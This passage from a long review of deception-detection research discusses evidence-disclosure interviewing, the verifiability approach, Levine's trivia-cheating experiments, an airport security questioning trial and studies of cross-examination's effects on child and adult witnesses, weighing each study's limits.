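Luke, Hartwig and colleagues (2015), in *Countermeasures Against the Strategic Use of Evidence Technique*, told some mock suspects beforehand which tactics the interviewer was likely to use. Informed guilty suspects planned differently and were more forthcoming than uninformed ones, but they still said less than innocent suspects, and the researchers judged the change to be relatively small. This is encouraging for the technique, although the suspects had only just learned about it. Someone with a lawyer, or with experience of several police interviews, might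 counter it better.

Suspects may not need to know the method to counter it if they can guess what evidence the police have. In a simulated act of terrorism with 143 participants, researchers told some participants that investigators might have collected surveillance camera footage. Guilty suspects adjusted their accounts to allow for this. Real suspects usually have some basis for guessing. European law requires the police to tell people they detain what they are accused of, and most people know that shops have cameras and that phones record where they have been.

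Suspects seem to decide what to admit partly by how damaging each admission would be, as well as by what they think the interviewer knows. In *What to Reveal and what to Conceal*, Srivatsav, Luke and colleagues (2019) found that 140 guilty suspects did not contradict the evidence more when interviewers withheld it, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Whatever the interviewer disclosed, suspects talked about the harmless parts of what they had done and withheld the incriminating parts. A second experiment with 216 people had the same result. Withholding a fact may therefore achieve little if the suspect would admit it anyway.

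The countermeasure has a drawback for the liar, even when it works. A thief who admits handling the briefcase has confirmed the opportunity to steal from it, and the police can check every extra detail of the invented errand. The interviewer may not be able to tell that the story is a lie, but learns more from it than from a flat denial.

### Wrong evidence and honest mistakes

In the mock thefts, the witnesses had seen the right person and the fingerprints were real, so an honest suspect could contradict the evidence only by mistake. In real cases, witnesses sometimes misidentify people, and an honest suspect whom a witness has wrongly placed in the shop will contradict the evidence by telling the truth.

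If trained interviewers questioned 50 innocent people and wrongly disbelieved 15% of them, as the Swedish trainees did, they would make seven or eight false accusations. If witnesses had mistaken ten of the 50 for somebody else, and the interviewers treated every contradiction as a lie, they would accuse all ten and about six of the other 40, roughly doubling the number of false accusations. The interviewers would have no warning from the method, because their reason for suspicion would look the same in both groups.

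One remedy is to disclose evidence in a way that tests the evidence as well as the suspect. In *Proximity-Based Evidence Disclosure*, Oleszkiewicz, Madfors and colleagues combined laboratory findings with the experience of homicide and robbery investigators, arguing that methods from controlled experiments need adapting before the police use them. Madfors, Oleszkiewicz and Jones argue that interviewers who learn to establish how reliable evidence is as they disclose it may become more willing to ask for clarification. They add that this could also help defence lawyers.

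Honest suspects also forget, and someone who moved a briefcase for two seconds on the way to a shelf may sincerely deny it a month later. One experiment with 42 high school students varied the delay before the interview and found that contradictions still distinguished liars from truth tellers, but the study was too small to estimate precisely how often honest people contradict the facts. Other innocent suspects have something unrelated to hide. A man who was in the shop with someone he shouldn't have been with has as much reason as the thief to deny being there, and research on innocent suspects with this kind of secret has found them less forthcoming.

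Brennen and Magnussen therefore treat a contradiction as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of guilt. They also consider the method unsuitable for mass screening, such as checking airport passengers, because it requires independent information about each person and takes a lot of interviewers' time. Screening would also lead to many false accusations. If one person in ten were lying and interviewers were as accurate as the Swedish trainees, only 39% of accusations would be correct. That percentage would be higher in police work, where presumably a much larger share of the people with evidence against them are guilty.

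### Lie detection or fact checking

A critic could object that this isn't lie detection, because the questioner already has evidence that exposes the lie. If a suspect denies touching a briefcase with their fingerprints on it, anyone who knows about the fingerprints can see that the denial is false. On this view, the method doesn't help someone who has to judge a statement without such evidence.

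Because everyone in the mock thefts had touched the briefcase, the fingerprints prove only that the suspect lied about touching it. To conclude that the suspect took the money, the interviewer has to reason that an innocent person would have had no motive for that lie. This inference depends on understanding how guilty and innocent people behave in interviews. The untrained trainees had the same facts and were right 56% of the time, which shows that the inference is not trivial.

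The method also resembles how people usually discover lies in everyday life, through physical evidence or a third party. In the 2002 study behind this finding, Hee Sun Park, Timothy Levine and three colleagues asked college students to recall a lie they had discovered and describe how they had found out. Only 2.4% had relied solely on the liar's words or manner at the time. About 11% mentioned behaviour together with some other source.

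The wording of the question accounts for part of this result. In *How People Really Suspect and Discover Lies*, Novotny, Carr and Frank (2018) pointed out that discovering a lie practically means obtaining proof of it, so they asked some students how they had discovered a lie and others how they had come to suspect one. Behaviour was the main reason for 1% of the discoveries and 43% of the suspicions. They concluded that behaviour often prompts people to look for evidence, which then reveals the lie. *How People Really Suspect Lies*, a re-examination of their data, argues instead that even suspicion tends to start with information other than behaviour, though behaviour matters more for suspicion than for discovery.

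People can't recall lies they never discovered, so surveys like these show what successful discoveries have in common but not how often people fail to detect lies. They also depend on memory, and a text message from a secret lover is easier to remember than a hesitation. Even so, their findings are consistent with the weak results of judges who can rely only on behaviour. Levine gives SUE as an example of questioning that can be highly effective.

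### Asking for details that somebody can check

A questioner with no evidence can still ask for details that the police can check later. The verifiability approach, which Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher introduced in 2014, is based on this idea. A suspect who says she was alone in her kitchen gives the police little to check, but if she says she was on the number 25 bus, they can look for the driver, other passengers and camera footage.

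Liars know that a detailed story is more convincing, but also that an investigator may check the details. Nahari and her co-authors therefore expected liars to give details that nobody can check in place of checkable ones. In their experiment, liars gave fewer checkable details than truth tellers did, but no more uncheckable ones.

A later analysis, described by Brennen and Magnussen, pooled 28 comparisons and found the same pattern. The difference in checkable details was d = 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.74). A judge who relied only on the number of checkable details would be right about 60% of the time, or between 55% and 64% across that interval. Verschuere and colleagues got better results from ratings of how easily someone could check an alibi, but only when they averaged many people's ratings.

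Even the 60% may be too high. Most of the studies were too small to measure the effect reliably, and none were done in the field. The people who devised the approach co-wrote many of the ones that found the largest effects. As with total details, an interviewer also has no standard for how many checkable details to expect from an honest person, so someone who really was alone in her kitchen will look like a liar by this measure.

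The 60% refers to counting checkable details, which an interviewer can do without verifying any of them. An interviewer who then examines the bus footage has independent evidence and can hold it back in a second interview. Researchers have also used game theory to study how much a liar should volunteer when a listener may check only some of the details.

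## Trials in which interviewers choose or follow up their own questions

Many interviewers have no evidence to check answers against, but they can still listen to an answer and decide what to ask next. Two groups of researchers who let interviewers do this have reported some of the highest accuracy in the field. Levine's group worked with students in a laboratory, and the British psychologists Thomas Ormerod and Coral Dando trained security agents at airports.

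### A trivia game and near-perfect interviewers

In Levine's experiments, a student and a partner answer trivia questions for a cash prize. The experimenter leaves the room, giving them a chance to cheat, and an interviewer later asks the student whether they cheated. The experimenter never tells anyone to lie. The students decide for themselves whether to cheat, so the proportion who cheat may be far from half.

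In *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014), one expert carried out 33 of these interviews and judged every student correctly. Five other experts then carried out 89 interviews between them. In 87 of those (97.8%) they were right about whether cheating had occurred, and in 85 (95.5%) they were right about who had cheated.

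Other students then watched recordings. The 136 who saw the first expert's interviews were right 79.1% of the time, and their most common score was a perfect one. The 34 who saw a sample of 36 interviews by the other five experts were right 93.6% of the time. Untrained people therefore came close to the experts' accuracy just by watching, so whatever the experts got out of the students was easy to see. In studies of cognitive load and related techniques, naive observers did little better than guessing.

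Chance can't explain results this good. The expert judged all 33 interviews correctly, so the expert's true accuracy on such interviews is very unlikely to be below 89%. It is less clear how far the result extends beyond six hand-picked interviewers, one trivia game and students who had, at most, cheating in that game to hide.

### Questions that help and questions that mislead

If experts succeed because of what they ask, other people should do better when they watch interviews that use the same kinds of questions. Levine, Blair and Clare (2014) tested this in six experiments in *Diagnostic Utility*, their term for how much a question helps a judge tell truths from lies. In the first three, well-chosen questions let both students and experienced judges exceed 70% accuracy. In the fourth and fifth, federal investigators' accuracy fell below chance because of the questions, but students were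 not misled. In the sixth, which compared three sets of questions, accuracy ranged from 32% with the worst set to 73% with the best.

Buckley and Fränz (2016), in *Deception Detection*, reproduce all three sets of questions. The first is short and mildly hostile. The interviewer asks whether the trivia questions were difficult, points out that the student did better than other groups, asks why, asks whether any cheating occurred, and finally asks, "Why should I believe you?" The second set adds questions about the student's background, such as how often they play trivia games, and asks what the partner would say.

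In the third set, the interviewer asks the student to describe the game in detail, say which answers the pair got right and explain how she knew each one. The student also has to describe what happened while the experimenter was out, predict what her partner will say about cheating and say what should happen to a cheater. If one answer were the capital of Mongolia, an honest student could explain how she knew it. A cheater would have to make up a source, and possibly one for every answer. Like the questions about rooms that only truth tellers had seen, asking how the student knew an answer works because an honest person has a memory to draw on.

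The first set gives the honest student nothing comparable. She can't prove that she didn't cheat, and being told that her score is suspiciously good may make her uneasy or defensive. A cheater has had time to expect the accusation and may deny it smoothly. Suppose judges believe 40% of the honest students and 70% of the cheaters. They correctly judge 40% of the truths and 30% of the lies, or 35% overall. Accuracy this far below 50% means that judges can see a difference between the two groups but draw the wrong conclusion from it.

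Investigators may be more prone to this error than students because they have learned to treat unease as a sign of guilt. That would explain the results of the fourth and fifth experiments. It also fits the sixth, in which experts did worse than non-experts on the first set and about as well as them on the third.

In an MBA project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Buckley and Fränz showed the interviews from the sixth experiment to 52 military officers from 23 countries. Two earlier projects at the school had used the same interviews. The table shows the accuracy of each group of judges. In the 2016 project, "experts" were the 15 officers who had regularly questioned people in their jobs.

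| Judges | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, experts | 29% | 64% | 72% |
| Original study, others | 39% | 67% | 73% |
| Naval school 2014, experts | 36% | 66% | 76% |
| Naval school 2014, others | 39% | 70% | 81% |
| Naval school 2015, experts | 31% | 54% | 71% |
| Naval school 2015, others | 36% | 50% | 64% |
| Naval school 2016, experts | 35% | 57% | 73% |
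| Naval school 2016, others | 37% | 53% | 66% |

All eight groups did at least 27 points better on the third set than on the first. Buckley and Fränz argue that Levine's findings are more credible because they now span several cultures. But every group watched the same twelve recordings, each about two minutes long, so the agreement shows only that different people react similarly to these recordings.

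Each question set had its own group of only four students, two who had cheated and two who had not. Two convincing cheaters and two awkward honest students could produce 35% accuracy whatever the interviewer asked. The researchers matched each cheater with an honest student of the same sex, race and similar appearance, but this doesn't make the two equally believable. In later work, Levine warns against experiments with so few speakers.

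The speakers alone are unlikely to explain the whole effect, since in the earlier experiments questions that misled investigators did not mislead students. Levine also published a 2017 study whose title reports strong question effects among US customs agents, and a 2023 test in South Korea. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly well supported. The size of the 41-point range probably depends partly on which twelve students happened to be on the tapes.

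### Confessions, and whether the task was too easy

Vrij, Meissner and Kassin (2015), in *Problems in expert deception detection and the risk of false confessions*, rejected the near-perfect scores of the expert study. They argued that truth tellers in the game could easily show they were honest, that the researchers counted confessions as successful detections, and that pressure that produces confessions can also make innocent people confess.

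The objection about confessions matters because they can greatly raise accuracy scores even when interviewers can't tell lies from truths. Suppose half of 100 students cheated, 80% of the cheaters confess and no honest student does. An interviewer who believes everyone who doesn't confess will be right about the 40 cheaters who confess and all 50 honest students, which is 90% accuracy. If only 20% of the cheaters confess, the same interviewer will be right 60% of the time.

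Levine and Blair (2018), in *Accurate expert deception detection*, replied that their critics' premises were false. They maintain that high accuracy is possible when what people say is informative in its context and the interrogator can seek an honest confession, and that both conditions are common outside the laboratory. Levine (2014), in *Active Deception Detection*, had already listed three parts of detecting lies actively: gathering information to check what people say, prompting cues, and encouraging honest admissions. On this view, a confession is a result of good questioning and should count toward the accuracy score.

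Counting confessions as successes is reasonable for a detective, because a true confession settles the matter better than any verdict based on someone's answers. But getting a confession depends on the liar giving in, which differs from recognizing a lie that the liar keeps up. An interviewer can't use a score that combines the two to judge how far to trust a denial.

The objection that the task was easy is weaker, at least in the form that Levine and Blair attribute to their critics, which is that anyone could have performed perfectly. In the question-choice experiments, people judging students who had played the same kind of game were right between about a third and about three quarters of the time. The game made honesty easy to demonstrate, but only if the interviewer asked the right questions. The event was recent and short, the honest students remembered it clearly, and the interviewer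 knew the trivia questions and the score and could ask the partner. An interviewer who knew less about what happened would find it harder to choose such questions. To show how much the experts' skill contributed, researchers would have to let novices question the same kind of students in their own way.

Researchers on both sides also have a stake in the dispute. In 2012 and 2013, the FBI's High Value Detainee Interrogation Group funded a project by Levine on how expert interrogation affects deception detection and confession rates. Vrij had developed rival interview methods, and Kassin is a leading researcher on false confessions.

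### Accusing people and bluffing them

Levine, Shulman and colleagues tested the effect of pressure directly in an experiment published in 2013. They gave 104 people a chance to cheat for a cash prize, then interviewed each person in one of four ways: the interviewer made no accusation, accused the person, asked a bait question (which hints that incriminating evidence may turn up), or falsely claimed to have evidence. Another 157 people watched the recordings and judged who was honest.

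The observers were right 72% of the time. Leaving out the confessions lowered this to 70%, and adjusting for the unequal numbers of truths and lies lowered it to 62%. That is still eight points above the usual 54%, but comparing the original 72% with 54% would overestimate the benefit by ten points.

The kind of interview made little difference to accuracy, to how often observers believed people or to how honest the interviewees seemed. The four interviews differed mainly in how they put pressure on people, and accusing or bluffing someone doesn't require an answer that only an honest person could give. The result is therefore consistent with the large effects of question choice.

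It did affect confessions, with a confession rate of 80% when the interviewer claimed false evidence and 20% in the non-accusatory interviews. Nobody confessed falsely, but this is weak evidence that claiming false evidence is safe for honest people. If about 60 of the 104 people were honest and the researchers divided them evenly, only about 15 honest people heard the false evidence. Finding no false confessions among 15 people is compatible with a true rate of almost one in five.

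Laboratory studies also leave out much of what makes people confess falsely. Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025) review research on tactics that can produce false confessions and on the people most vulnerable to them. A technique might be harmless to a student in a short interview about a trivia game but dangerous to a frightened teenager or a person with an intellectual disability who has spent hours in a police station. Interviewers who count every confession as a success will not find out which ones were false.

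### Accusation against information gathering

*Cues to Deception and Ability to Detect Lies* (Vrij, Mann and colleagues, 2007) compared interview styles without relying on confessions. It used the same Connect 4 game and missing £10 as the experiment on telling stories backwards. One uniformed police officer interviewed all 120 students, each in one of three styles, with 20 liars and 20 truth tellers per style.

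In the information-gathering interviews, the officer asked students to describe the game in as much detail as possible and followed up on what they mentioned, such as by asking what the person who wiped the blackboard looked like. In the accusatory interviews, he asked whether they were sure they were telling the truth and said their reactions suggested they were hiding something. The third style was the behaviour analysis interview, from an influential American police manual. It starts with an open request for an account, followed by 15 standard questions, such as who would have had the best opportunity to take the money.

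Reid and Associates, the company that teaches the method, claims to have trained more than 300,000 law enforcement professionals. According to the manual, honest people will be more helpful than liars in answering the standard questions, because they expect the interview to clear them. In two earlier experiments, however, Vrij found that truthful suspects were less helpful than liars.

People who were accused mostly gave short denials, and those interviews contained the fewest verbal cues to lying. Someone who answers only "I didn't take it" gives no details to judge. If the reasoning behind active questioning is right, the more detailed answers in the information-gathering interviews should have helped people judge who was lying.

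The stronger cues did not help the 68 police officers who watched some of the recordings, and their accuracy did not differ between the three styles. An interview can therefore produce stronger cues without improving observers' judgments, as happened with naive observers of other interview methods. However, the officers wrongly accused more truth tellers after watching accusatory interviews than after watching information-gathering ones. They were also more confident when they judged someone to be lying, but only after accusatory interviews.

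The officers were watching a colleague who asked most of his questions from a list, so the study provides little evidence about how well they could have detected lies by asking their own. It does suggest that accusing people disadvantages honest suspects without improving accuracy.

### The airport trial

Airline security interviews are a harder test, because agents have only a few minutes with each passenger, know almost nothing about them and meet very few liars. American rules require a security interview for everyone who flies to the United States from abroad on a US airline. In the standard version, agents ask every passenger the same questions and look for suspicious signs, such as sweating, agitation or unsuitable clothes.

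Ormerod and Dando developed an alternative called Controlled Cognitive Engagement. The agent starts with friendly conversation, which shows how the passenger normally talks. The agent then asks open questions that commit the passenger to an account of who they are and what they do. To test the account, the agent asks about something the passenger ought to know if the account is true but is unlikely to have prepared. The agent can go through this cycle three times before deciding whether to clear the passenger or send them for further checks.

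*Right questions could help spot devious air passengers* (Bower) gives the example of a passenger who claims to have studied at Oxford. An agent might ask how to get from the railway station to the university by public transport. Liars tend to become less talkative and informative after a few such questions, and the agent looks for that change. The agent doesn't need to know the answer, whereas the Strategic Use of Evidence requires independent information about each person. The test question has to fit what the passenger has just said, so the agent can't read it from a list.

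*Finding a needle in a haystack* (Ormerod and Dando, 2015) describes a double-blind randomised trial of the method at international airports. Bower reports that the researchers randomly assigned 79 of 162 agents from seven European airports to two weeks of training, half in a classroom and half on the job. The 77 who passed the course then used the new method for eight months, while the other 83 agents continued with the standard one. Interviews lasted about three minutes with either method.

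The researchers also sent 204 mock passengers through security, roughly one for every 1,000 genuine passengers. Each had a false story about their background and a week to research and rehearse it. They were paid the equivalent of about $95, or twice that if they fooled an agent.

Agents who used the new method detected 66% of the mock passengers, while those who looked for suspicious signs detected fewer than 5%. If agents tried each method on about 200 mock passengers, sampling error alone would put the new method's true rate between about 59% and 72%, so the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

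Accounts of the trial differ slightly, but not enough to affect the result. A World Economic Forum article (2014) gives the number of trained agents as 97, and the University of Westminster's *Making airports safer and kinder* mentions eight airports instead of seven.

### How many flagged passengers would be lying

A detection rate of 66% means little without the false-alarm rate, since an agent who flagged everyone would catch every liar. Bower reports that agents judged "a fraction of 1 percent" of genuine passengers to be deceptive, whichever method they used, and that the rate had been similar in the six months before the trial, but he gives no separate figure for each method. The table therefore shows three possible false-alarm rates for 100,000 passengers, 100 of them lying. The new method would catch 66 of the liars and the standard method about five.

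| Honest passengers flagged | Number flagged by mistake | Flagged passengers who are lying: new method | Flagged passengers who are lying: standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 40% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 12% | 1% |
| 1% | 999 | 6% | 0.5% |

Most flagged passengers would be honest at any of these rates, but the new method would make a flag roughly eight to thirteen times more informative. Because a flag leads only to a closer search, an airport might well accept several mistakes for each liar caught. The researchers don't know how many of the genuine passengers were lying. If any were, the agents did slightly better than the table shows.

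The researchers chose a rate of one liar in 1,000 for the trial. The people airport security is meant to stop are much rarer. If they made up one in a million passengers, and agents flagged 0.1% of everyone else, agents would raise about 1,500 false alarms for every such person they caught.

Detecting 66% of liars with under 1% false alarms is remarkable. If passengers' apparent dishonesty followed a bell curve with the same spread among liars and truth tellers, these rates would correspond to a d-prime above 2.7. An agent that good would be right more than 90% of the time in a laboratory study with half lies and half truths. Contradictions in SUE interviews separate guilty from innocent suspects less sharply, even though the interviewer has evidence. In the laboratory study by Ormerod and Parkhouse, interviewers who asked unanticipated questions about space and time wrongly disbelieved 25%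 of truth tellers.

The mock passengers' task may explain part of this. They had to pretend to have a background they had known for only a week, and the agents asked about that background, while genuine passengers talked about their own lives. A smuggler or terrorist using their real identity could answer truthfully about everything except the contents of a bag or the purpose of the trip. The method should work best against people with a false identity, and the trial doesn't show how well it works against those who need to tell only one lie.

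Bower reports another objection, from the psychologist Mark Frank. The mock passengers knew they were in no danger of arrest or public shame, so they may have shown none of the nervousness that the standard method looks for, which would make the test unfair to that method. But the earlier evidence that high stakes make honest people look nervous too suggests that real danger wouldn't necessarily help agents who rely on such signs.

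### How much the weak comparison explains

The standard interview hardly counts as questioning. Dando and Ormerod (2020), in *Aviation security by consent*, analysed recordings of 120 genuine passengers at Heathrow, 60 under each procedure.

| Average per interview | New method | Suspicious signs |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 10 | 27 |
| Words spoken by the passenger | 203 | 26 |
| Pieces of information revealed | 18 | 1 |

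Passengers in the standard interview said about one word per question, too little for anyone to judge a story, and frequent flyers sometimes answered before the agent had finished asking. The trial therefore compares a conversation with something close to a checklist, and the gap of more than 60 points reflects the weakness of the checklist as much as the strength of the conversation.

Even so, replacing the checklist with a stronger comparison wouldn't lower the 66%. The standard method's detection rate was already close to the minimum, because agents who picked passengers at random at the same low rate would have caught fewer than 1% of the liars. The comparison also rules out the possibility that the mock passengers were caught because they looked out of place for reasons unrelated to their stories. If they had looked out of place, agents watching for odd appearance and behaviour should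 have noticed more than one in twenty of them.

The trial can't show which part of the new method made it more effective, because the method changed the agents' training, their goal, the tone of the conversation, how much passengers said and the kind of questions they faced. Perhaps a friendly three-minute chat with open questions would have caught half of the liars without any test of expected knowledge. This is unlikely, since ordinary conversation adds little in the laboratory, but settling the question would require a third group of agents trained to have such a chat.

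The agents who used the method had also just been trained, and liars had not had a chance to learn about it. Someone who knows that the agent will ask for local knowledge can choose a cover story close to their own life. In slides with the same title as the trial paper, Ormerod and Dando (2015) list two rounds of testing, with detection rates of 63.4% in January 2012 and 74.1% in June. The agents' skill evidently didn't fade, but the mock passengers in June were presumably as new to the method as those in January.

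The slides also disclose that Ormerod and Dando market products based on the method through a company, Controlled Cognitive Engagement Ltd, and that the field trial cost $500,000. The British Ministry of Defence, the European Union and the US Department of Homeland Security funded their work. The people who designed the method and stand to profit from it also designed the test, chose how to prepare the mock passengers and analysed the results. Random assignment and double-blinding limit how much this could have influenced the detection rates, but not how much it could have influenced the choice of lies or of the comparison method.

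By 2015, according to Ormerod and Dando, agents had used the method on more than three million passengers. No independent team appears to have repeated the trial. Genuine passengers at Heathrow who went through the new interview rated it more enjoyable than the standard one (4.5 against 3.1 on a five-point scale) and did not find it significantly less acceptable. One passenger was unsure whether it had been a security check.

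## Research on cross-examination in court

In most interview experiments, the person who asked the questions also judged the answers, but in a jury trial, lawyers ask the questions and jurors decide whom to believe. The side that called the witness goes first and lets the witness tell the story, which is called direct examination. The opposing lawyer then cross-examines the witness.

*Disorder in the courtroom?* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012) says that a cross-examining lawyer aims to get the witness to agree to facts that help the lawyer's side, and to discredit the witness or the rest of their evidence. Investigators do best with open questions because they want information, but legal textbooks advise cross-examiners to avoid such questions because a free answer may hurt their case. Most cross-examination questions are therefore leading, meaning they suggest the answer the lawyer wants,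 as in "You never got into the front seat at any stage, did you?" Lawyers also jump between topics so that the witness can't see where the questions are heading.

The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", and US Supreme Court justices have quoted him in several cases (Greathouse, 2009, *Does Cross-Examination Help Jurors Detect Deception?*). American courts are wary of second-hand testimony largely because nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker. Practitioners have been just as confident. *The Art of Cross-Examination* (Wellman, 1903), a manual that lawyers still use, opens with a quotation calling cross-examination "the surest test of truth".

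Many lawyers also believe that an honest witness has nothing to fear from cross-examination. If that is right, and jurors can tell when a witness is struggling, hostile questions should expose liars with little harm to anyone else.

### Honest witnesses

Zajac and two colleagues studied transcripts of trials in which children aged 5 to 13 said they had been sexually abused. Under cross-examination, 75% of the children changed at least one part of their evidence, and some withdrew their allegations. But the transcripts can't show whether these changes made the evidence more or less accurate.

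Zajac and Hayne (2003) took five- and six-year-olds on a surprise trip to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked the children about the trip, finishing with four yes-or-no questions, such as whether they had tried on handcuffs. Eight months after that, the children watched the recording of their interview, and an interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, right or wrong. The interviewer asked leading or confusing questions about each answer ("The handcuffs would have been pretty heavy, were they?") and then gave a reason for not believing it, for example that somebody had told the child to say it.

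Of these children, 85% changed at least one answer and a third changed all four. They changed correct answers as readily as wrong ones, and by the end their answers were no more accurate than guesses. This was true even of children who had begun with four correct answers.

Nine- and ten-year-olds did better when the researchers repeated the experiment in 2006. They were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but their accuracy still fell considerably because they changed 43% of their correct answers. For example, if 90 of 100 first answers were correct, changing 43% of those would leave about 51 correct, and correcting all ten errors would raise the total to only about 61. Department of Justice Canada's *Children's in-court evidence* lists several later experiments with similar results and says the effect persists in adolescents.

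In another experiment, children did just as badly when the cross-examination came one to three days after the first interview as when it came eight months after, so forgetting doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. A week after being cross-examined, they answered the original questions again for an adult who had been on the trip with them, and their accuracy returned to its earlier level. They had apparently remembered the truth and agreed with the interviewer anyway. Simply repeating the original questions also lowered accuracy, but cross-examination lowered it several times as much.

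Adults also change their evidence under cross-examination. In real sexual offence trials, adult complainants did so as often as children. In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony* (Valentine and Maras, 2011), a trainee barrister cross-examined adults about a filmed crime about four weeks after they saw it. Half had earlier picked up false information by discussing the film with another witness. After the cross-examination, the two groups were equally accurate, and people in both had changed correct answers as well as incorrect ones. Zajac and colleagues count four such experiments with adults, and accuracy fell significantly in three of them.

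These experiments differ from trials in ways that could make the harm look either larger or smaller than it is. Most used a script designed to overturn every answer, whereas a real lawyer attacks only the answers that hurt the client. But Zajac's interviewers were polite, asked at most about 40 questions and worked in a room at the child's school, while a real cross-examination can last for hours. In one small study, experienced trial lawyers used their own questions to cross-examine twelve children aged three to five who had earlier been misled by repeated suggestive interviews. Many of the children who had come to believe something false corrected it under cross-examination, but the overall improvement could have been due to chance.

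Practice answering cross-examination questions helps witnesses somewhat. In one approach, children aged five to ten spent about 20 minutes answering such questions on an unrelated topic, with feedback. When later cross-examined, they changed fewer of their correct answers than other children did. They corrected just as many of their errors, so the practice had not simply made them less willing to change answers. Their accuracy still fell, and the benefit of the practice faded with time. Warning children that the questions would be difficult was not enough.

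### Liars under the same questions

Harm to honest witnesses might be acceptable if cross-examination harmed liars much more. Any form of cross-examination, including the versions in some AI debate experiments, gives a judge useful information only if it damages false accounts more than true ones. The invented figures below show what a judge could learn from seeing which witnesses back down, if 50 of 100 are lying.

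| Liars who back down (of 50) | Honest witnesses who back down (of 50) | Share of those backing down who lied | Share of those standing firm who were honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 75% | 67% |
| 30 | 30 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 30 | 25% | 33% |

In the middle row, most of the liars break under questioning, which would look impressive in court, but the judge learns nothing from it. In the last row, a judge who trusts the witnesses that stand firm will usually be wrong.

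*The Diagnostic Value of Children's Responses to Cross-Examination Questioning* (Zajac, Irvine and colleagues, 2016) tested whether questioning could distinguish children who were lying from children who told the same story truthfully. In the experiment, 65 children aged 6 to 11 played computer games with a parent. Half of the parents coached their child to say that two activities had taken place when they hadn't. For the other children, the activities were real. The researchers then reinterviewed the 56 children who had reported both activities, truthfully or not. When asked neutral questions, liars and truth tellers both tended to repeat what they had said before. Cross-examination made the liars more accurate and the truth tellers correspondingly less accurate, so the answers still didn't show who was lying.

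The direction of the questions explains this result. The interviewer challenged every child's claim that the activities had happened, which pushed the liars towards the truth and the honest children away from it. Children who gave in to this pressure would produce the same pattern, regardless of what they knew about the activities.

Fogliati and Bussey (2015), in *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, studied 149 children aged about six and nine. Some had seen a misdeed and were not coached. Others had seen it and were coached to deny it, or had not seen it and were coached to allege it. Most of the coached children lied as instructed in the first interview. Cross-examination led more of them to tell the truth about the misdeed than repeating the first interview did, but it also led honest children to retract true allegations.

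A different style of questioning may avoid this trade-off. Fogliati (2022), in *The effects of cross-examination on children's reports*, a doctoral thesis completed in 2014, tested an alternative cross-examination on 157 children aged eight to ten. It was as effective as conventional cross-examination at uncovering coached lies, and honest children kept to their true reports more often than under conventional cross-examination. This difference would help a judge tell true reports from lies, although a child repeating a parent's lie may give it up much more easily than an adult lying to protect himself.

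### Whether jurors can tell the difference

Jurors may discount a witness's retraction if the questioning was unsuitable. In a 2012 experiment by Zajac and Hayne, mock jurors convicted less often when a child withdrew an allegation after suitable questions, but not significantly less often when the questions were unsuitable. In a 1988 study, witnesses to a filmed abduction answered less accurately under cross-examination than under direct examination, but mock jurors who watched them found the cross-examination more helpful for working out what had happened.

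Most research on jurors concerns witnesses' honest mistakes, not lies. In 1979, Wells, Lindsay and Ferguson staged a theft and cross-examined witnesses who had picked out either the right person or the wrong one. When the questions were leading, mock jurors believed 84% of the accurate witnesses and 73% of the mistaken ones. When the questions were mostly open and didn't look for contradictions, jurors believed 76% of the accurate witnesses and 86% of the mistaken ones. With equal numbers of accurate and mistaken witnesses, jurors were right about 56% of the time after leading questions and 45% after the others. The gain from leading questions looks large mainly because the comparison group did worse than guessing, as in several interview experiments.

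Critics objected that research assistants had asked the questions, so in 1989 Lindsay, Wells and O'Connor used lawyers in a real courthouse. Mock jurors believed 68% of the accurate witnesses and 70% of the mistaken ones, and the lawyers' experience made no difference. Witnesses become harder to assess after hearing that they identified the right person, because mistaken ones start to sound like accurate ones. Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2023) found that cross-examination did not undo this effect (*Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony*).

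Direct tests with lying witnesses are very rare. Greathouse found none before her own doctoral study. In it, students went on a scavenger hunt with a partner who was secretly working for her, and watched the partner either pocket a wallet or put it back. The students then testified in a mock courtroom about whether the partner had stolen it, and half of them were told to lie. Those who convinced three of their four jurors entered a draw for $100 prizes.

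A third of the witnesses faced no cross-examination. A research assistant asked the rest scripted questions about a security recording that showed both the witness and the partner beside the wallet. In the traditional version, which followed trial manuals, he brought up the recording at the start. In the other, he kept it until the end, as in interviews that hold back evidence. Greathouse edited the testimony of 105 witnesses into half-hour trials and showed them to 419 members of the public eligible for jury service.

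Neither kind of cross-examination helped the jurors tell lying witnesses from truthful ones. Lying witnesses reported more discomfort when they heard about the recording late (5.7 on a nine-point scale) than under traditional questioning (3.9), while honest witnesses reported about the same discomfort either way. Jurors rated witnesses who heard about the recording late as less consistent (6.2 against 8.2), whether or not the witness was lying, but this didn't affect how truthful they thought the witness was.

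The experiment had about 35 witnesses per condition, so it could have missed a modest benefit. It was also a weak test of holding back evidence, because the recording showed only where people had stood. That fitted both the true story and the false one, so a liar had little reason to deny it. In the mock thefts where the method worked, the evidence concerned something the thief wanted to hide.

The assistant who led the direct examinations detected lies better than the jurors did. This assistant spent about ten minutes preparing each witness, without knowing who would lie, and afterwards rated liars as more deceptive than truth tellers (4.5 against 2.4 on a nine-point scale). The cross-examining assistant's ratings showed no such difference. Only one person filled each role, so the contrast may reflect individual skill. Another possible explanation is that a relaxed conversation, in which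 the witness is still working out what to say, reveals more than a series of hostile questions.

A hostile question can damage a witness's credibility even if it has no basis in fact. Kassin, Williams and Saunders (1990) gave people transcripts of a rape trial in which a lawyer began by asking an expert witness whether colleagues thought poorly of the expert's work. The question lowered the expert's credibility even when the expert denied the suggestion, or when the other side objected and the lawyer withdrew the question. A similar attack on the complainant did not lower her credibility, perhaps because people expected a lawyer to attack her and so ignored it.

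### Contradictions with documents and other witnesses

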